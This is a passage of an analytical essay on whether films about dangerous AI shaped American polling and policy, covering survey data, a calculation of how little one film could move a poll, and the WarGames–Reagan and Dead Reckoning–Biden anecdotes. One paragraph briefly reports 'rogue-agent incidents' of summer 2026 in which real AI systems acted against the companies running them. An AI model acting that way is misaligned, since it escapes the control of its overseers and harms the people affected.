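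AI use has become much more common, at work and elsewhere. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that about half of adults use chatbots, up substantially from the summer of 2024. Gizmodo's *People Hate AI Even More Than They Hate ICE, Poll Finds* describes a poll in which use rose from 48% in December 2025 to 56% in March 2026, although 57% of respondents thought the risks outweighed the benefits. Using AI may have shown some people what it could do to their jobs. But in the Chapman survey, 46% of weekly users feared its effect on politics, compared with 55% of people who never used it. This could be because using AI reduces fear, or because less fearful people are more willing to use it.

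The evidence that the rogue-agent incidents of summer 2026 made people more afraid of AI is surprisingly thin, given that real AI systems did roughly what the films had shown. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. But an attack on a technology company could well frighten people about the future without changing what they expect in their daily lives. Testing this would require a poll that asked the same question about extinction in June and again in August.

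**Warnings from AI company leaders** were most prominent just before Politico's poll. A researcher had left Anthropic saying that AI could kill everyone, and Amodei's essay had appeared the day before the fieldwork began. Having seen that weekend's news probably primed some respondents and raised the numbers somewhat. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, notes that only 26% of respondents dismissed such warnings as a marketing stunt. Yet 74% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People may find a warning more believable when it seems to go against the speaker's interests.

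Few people mention fiction when pollsters let them answer in their own words. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports that when voters were asked for their reaction to AI, 1% mentioned science fiction and 5% mentioned threats to jobs. In the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, says his main worry is losing his job to self-driving trucks, then brings up *The Terminator* and adds, "People relate to that". His worry seems to come from his work, and the film gives him a way to talk about a technology he feels he can't control.

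The films may still have had some effect, but jobs and the arrival of ChatGPT better explain most of the rise, partly because they reached nearly everybody.

### What one film could do to a poll

Suppose 3 million of the roughly 270 million adults in the United States see a film about AI risk, and that a net 20% of them change their answer to a pollster's question. "Net" means after subtracting anyone who changes in the opposite direction. The effect on the national figure is then:

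change = (3 million × 0.20) ÷ 270 million ≈ 0.0022, or about 0.2 percentage points

Both assumptions are generous. Three million is about 28 times the estimated cinema audience for *The AI Doc* in its first two weeks, not counting people who watched it at home. The average story in the experiments that Rahmani and colleagues pooled would change about 10 answers in 100, half as many as assumed here.

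A change of 0.2 points is far too small for these polls to detect. On the same assumptions, the film would need about 34 million viewers to produce a difference of 2.5 points in Pew's polling. To detect a 0.2-point change reliably, a pollster would need to survey about 800,000 people before the film and another 800,000 after it.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked Americans the same questions about AI in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. The two surveys happened to fall before and after the release of *The AI Doc*. But each had only about 1,300 respondents, so differences of up to 3.8 points between them could easily be due to chance. Even if the film influenced its viewers as much as its makers hoped, these surveys could not detect the effect.

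Asking respondents whether they had seen the film wouldn't help much. If 3 million adults had seen it, a survey the size of Pew's would include about 39 of them.

The same calculation applies to the jump in 2023. *M3GAN* and *Dead Reckoning* together earned about $270 million in American and Canadian cinemas, or about 22 million tickets at $12 each. If every ticket went to a different American adult and a net 20% of them changed their answer, the two films would account for about 1.6 of the 14 points.

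This is an upper bound only on the direct effect on viewers, and it leaves out several ways a film could matter:

- Journalists write about films, and many more people read the articles than buy tickets. The controversy around *The Day After* seems to have affected people who hadn't watched it.
- Viewers talk to their friends. For the effect to reach 2.5 points, each viewer who changed their answer would have to change the answers of about ten other people.
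- Films may have a cumulative effect. *The Terminator* came out 37 years before Pew's first survey in this series, so any fear it created is already in the 37% of 2021.
- A few viewers have far more power than the rest.

### Reagan and *WarGames*

In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager looking for new computer games breaks into a military computer by telephone. The computer, which has replaced the officers who launch America's nuclear missiles, starts what the boy thinks is a game of global thermonuclear war. It can't tell the game from reality and nearly fires the missiles.

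The journalist Fred Kaplan writes in *Dark Territory* (2016), a history of cyber war, that Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. The following Wednesday, at a White House meeting about nuclear arms, Reagan described the plot and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether such a thing could really happen. In Kaplan's account, Vessey looked into it and told Reagan a week later that "the problem is much worse than you think."

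After studies and meetings, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 on 17 September 1984. It set a national policy for protecting computer and telecommunications systems and gave the National Security Agency (NSA) a leading role. If Kaplan is right, a film led Reagan to ask a question, and his officials turned the answer into policy within 15 months. This is probably the best available example of a film about a dangerous computer affecting government.

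But officials had been working on the problem for years. The computer scientist Willis Ware had warned in 1967 that networked computers would be hard to keep secure, and later led a Defense Department study of the subject. President Carter had signed a directive on protecting telecommunications in 1977, and the Pentagon had set up a computer security centre at the NSA in 1981. In the summer of 1983, after Reagan's question, the public learned that young hackers from Milwaukee had broken into computers at Los Alamos National Laboratory and elsewhere. The break-ins would have been a good reason for a new policy even if Reagan had never seen the film.

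Ware had also advised the *WarGames* screenwriters, so an expert's warning that had gone largely unheeded for 16 years reached the president through a thriller. This supports the argument that entertainment can influence policy, but it also shows why the episode would be hard to repeat with AI risk. The film raised a factual question that a general could answer within a week, and an agency with the relevant skills was ready to take charge. A president who asked whether a superintelligence could escape human control would get several contradictory answers.

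Reagan's directive also covered only the protection of computer systems from intruders and spies, while much of the danger in *WarGames* comes from letting a machine decide when to launch missiles. Members of Congress disliked how much power the directive gave a military intelligence agency over civilian computers, and in 1987 they passed a law that moved much of the responsibility to a civilian agency.

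Selection bias is also a problem. Reagan watched several hundred films as president, and people remember the ones that came before a decision. He saw *The Day After* a few months later and took it as support for the policy he already had.

### Biden and *Mission: Impossible*

The story about Joe Biden comes from Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, who helped lead the White House's work on AI. Reed told the Associated Press in October 2023 that he and Biden had watched *Dead Reckoning* at Camp David one weekend. In the film's opening minutes, the Entity tricks a submarine crew into sinking their own vessel. Reed said that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI, he "saw plenty more to worry about".

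Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their safety tests, and it also dealt with fraud, privacy, discrimination and jobs. Many people have since repeated the story as if the film had caused the order. Reed didn't claim that, and his remark was as much a joke as an explanation. He was also promoting the order that day, and an anecdote about Biden watching a Tom Cruise film was more appealing than an account of him reading memos.

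The dates make it very unlikely that *Dead Reckoning* started the White House's work on its AI executive order. The White House had published a set of principles for AI in October 2022, and Biden had joined a meeting with the heads of AI companies in May 2023. The film opened in the United States on 12 July. On 21 July, when the White House announced voluntary safety commitments from seven companies, it said it was already developing an executive order. For the film to have prompted the order, Biden would have had to see it and his staff begin work within nine days of its release.

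The film could still have made him more impatient or more interested in the details. But the Associated Press reported that Biden had also seen fake AI images of himself and his dog, and had learned how software can clone a voice from a few seconds of audio. Those demonstrations are at least as likely to have impressed him, because they were real.

So the film may have added to Biden's concern, but he would almost certainly have signed an order without it. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.
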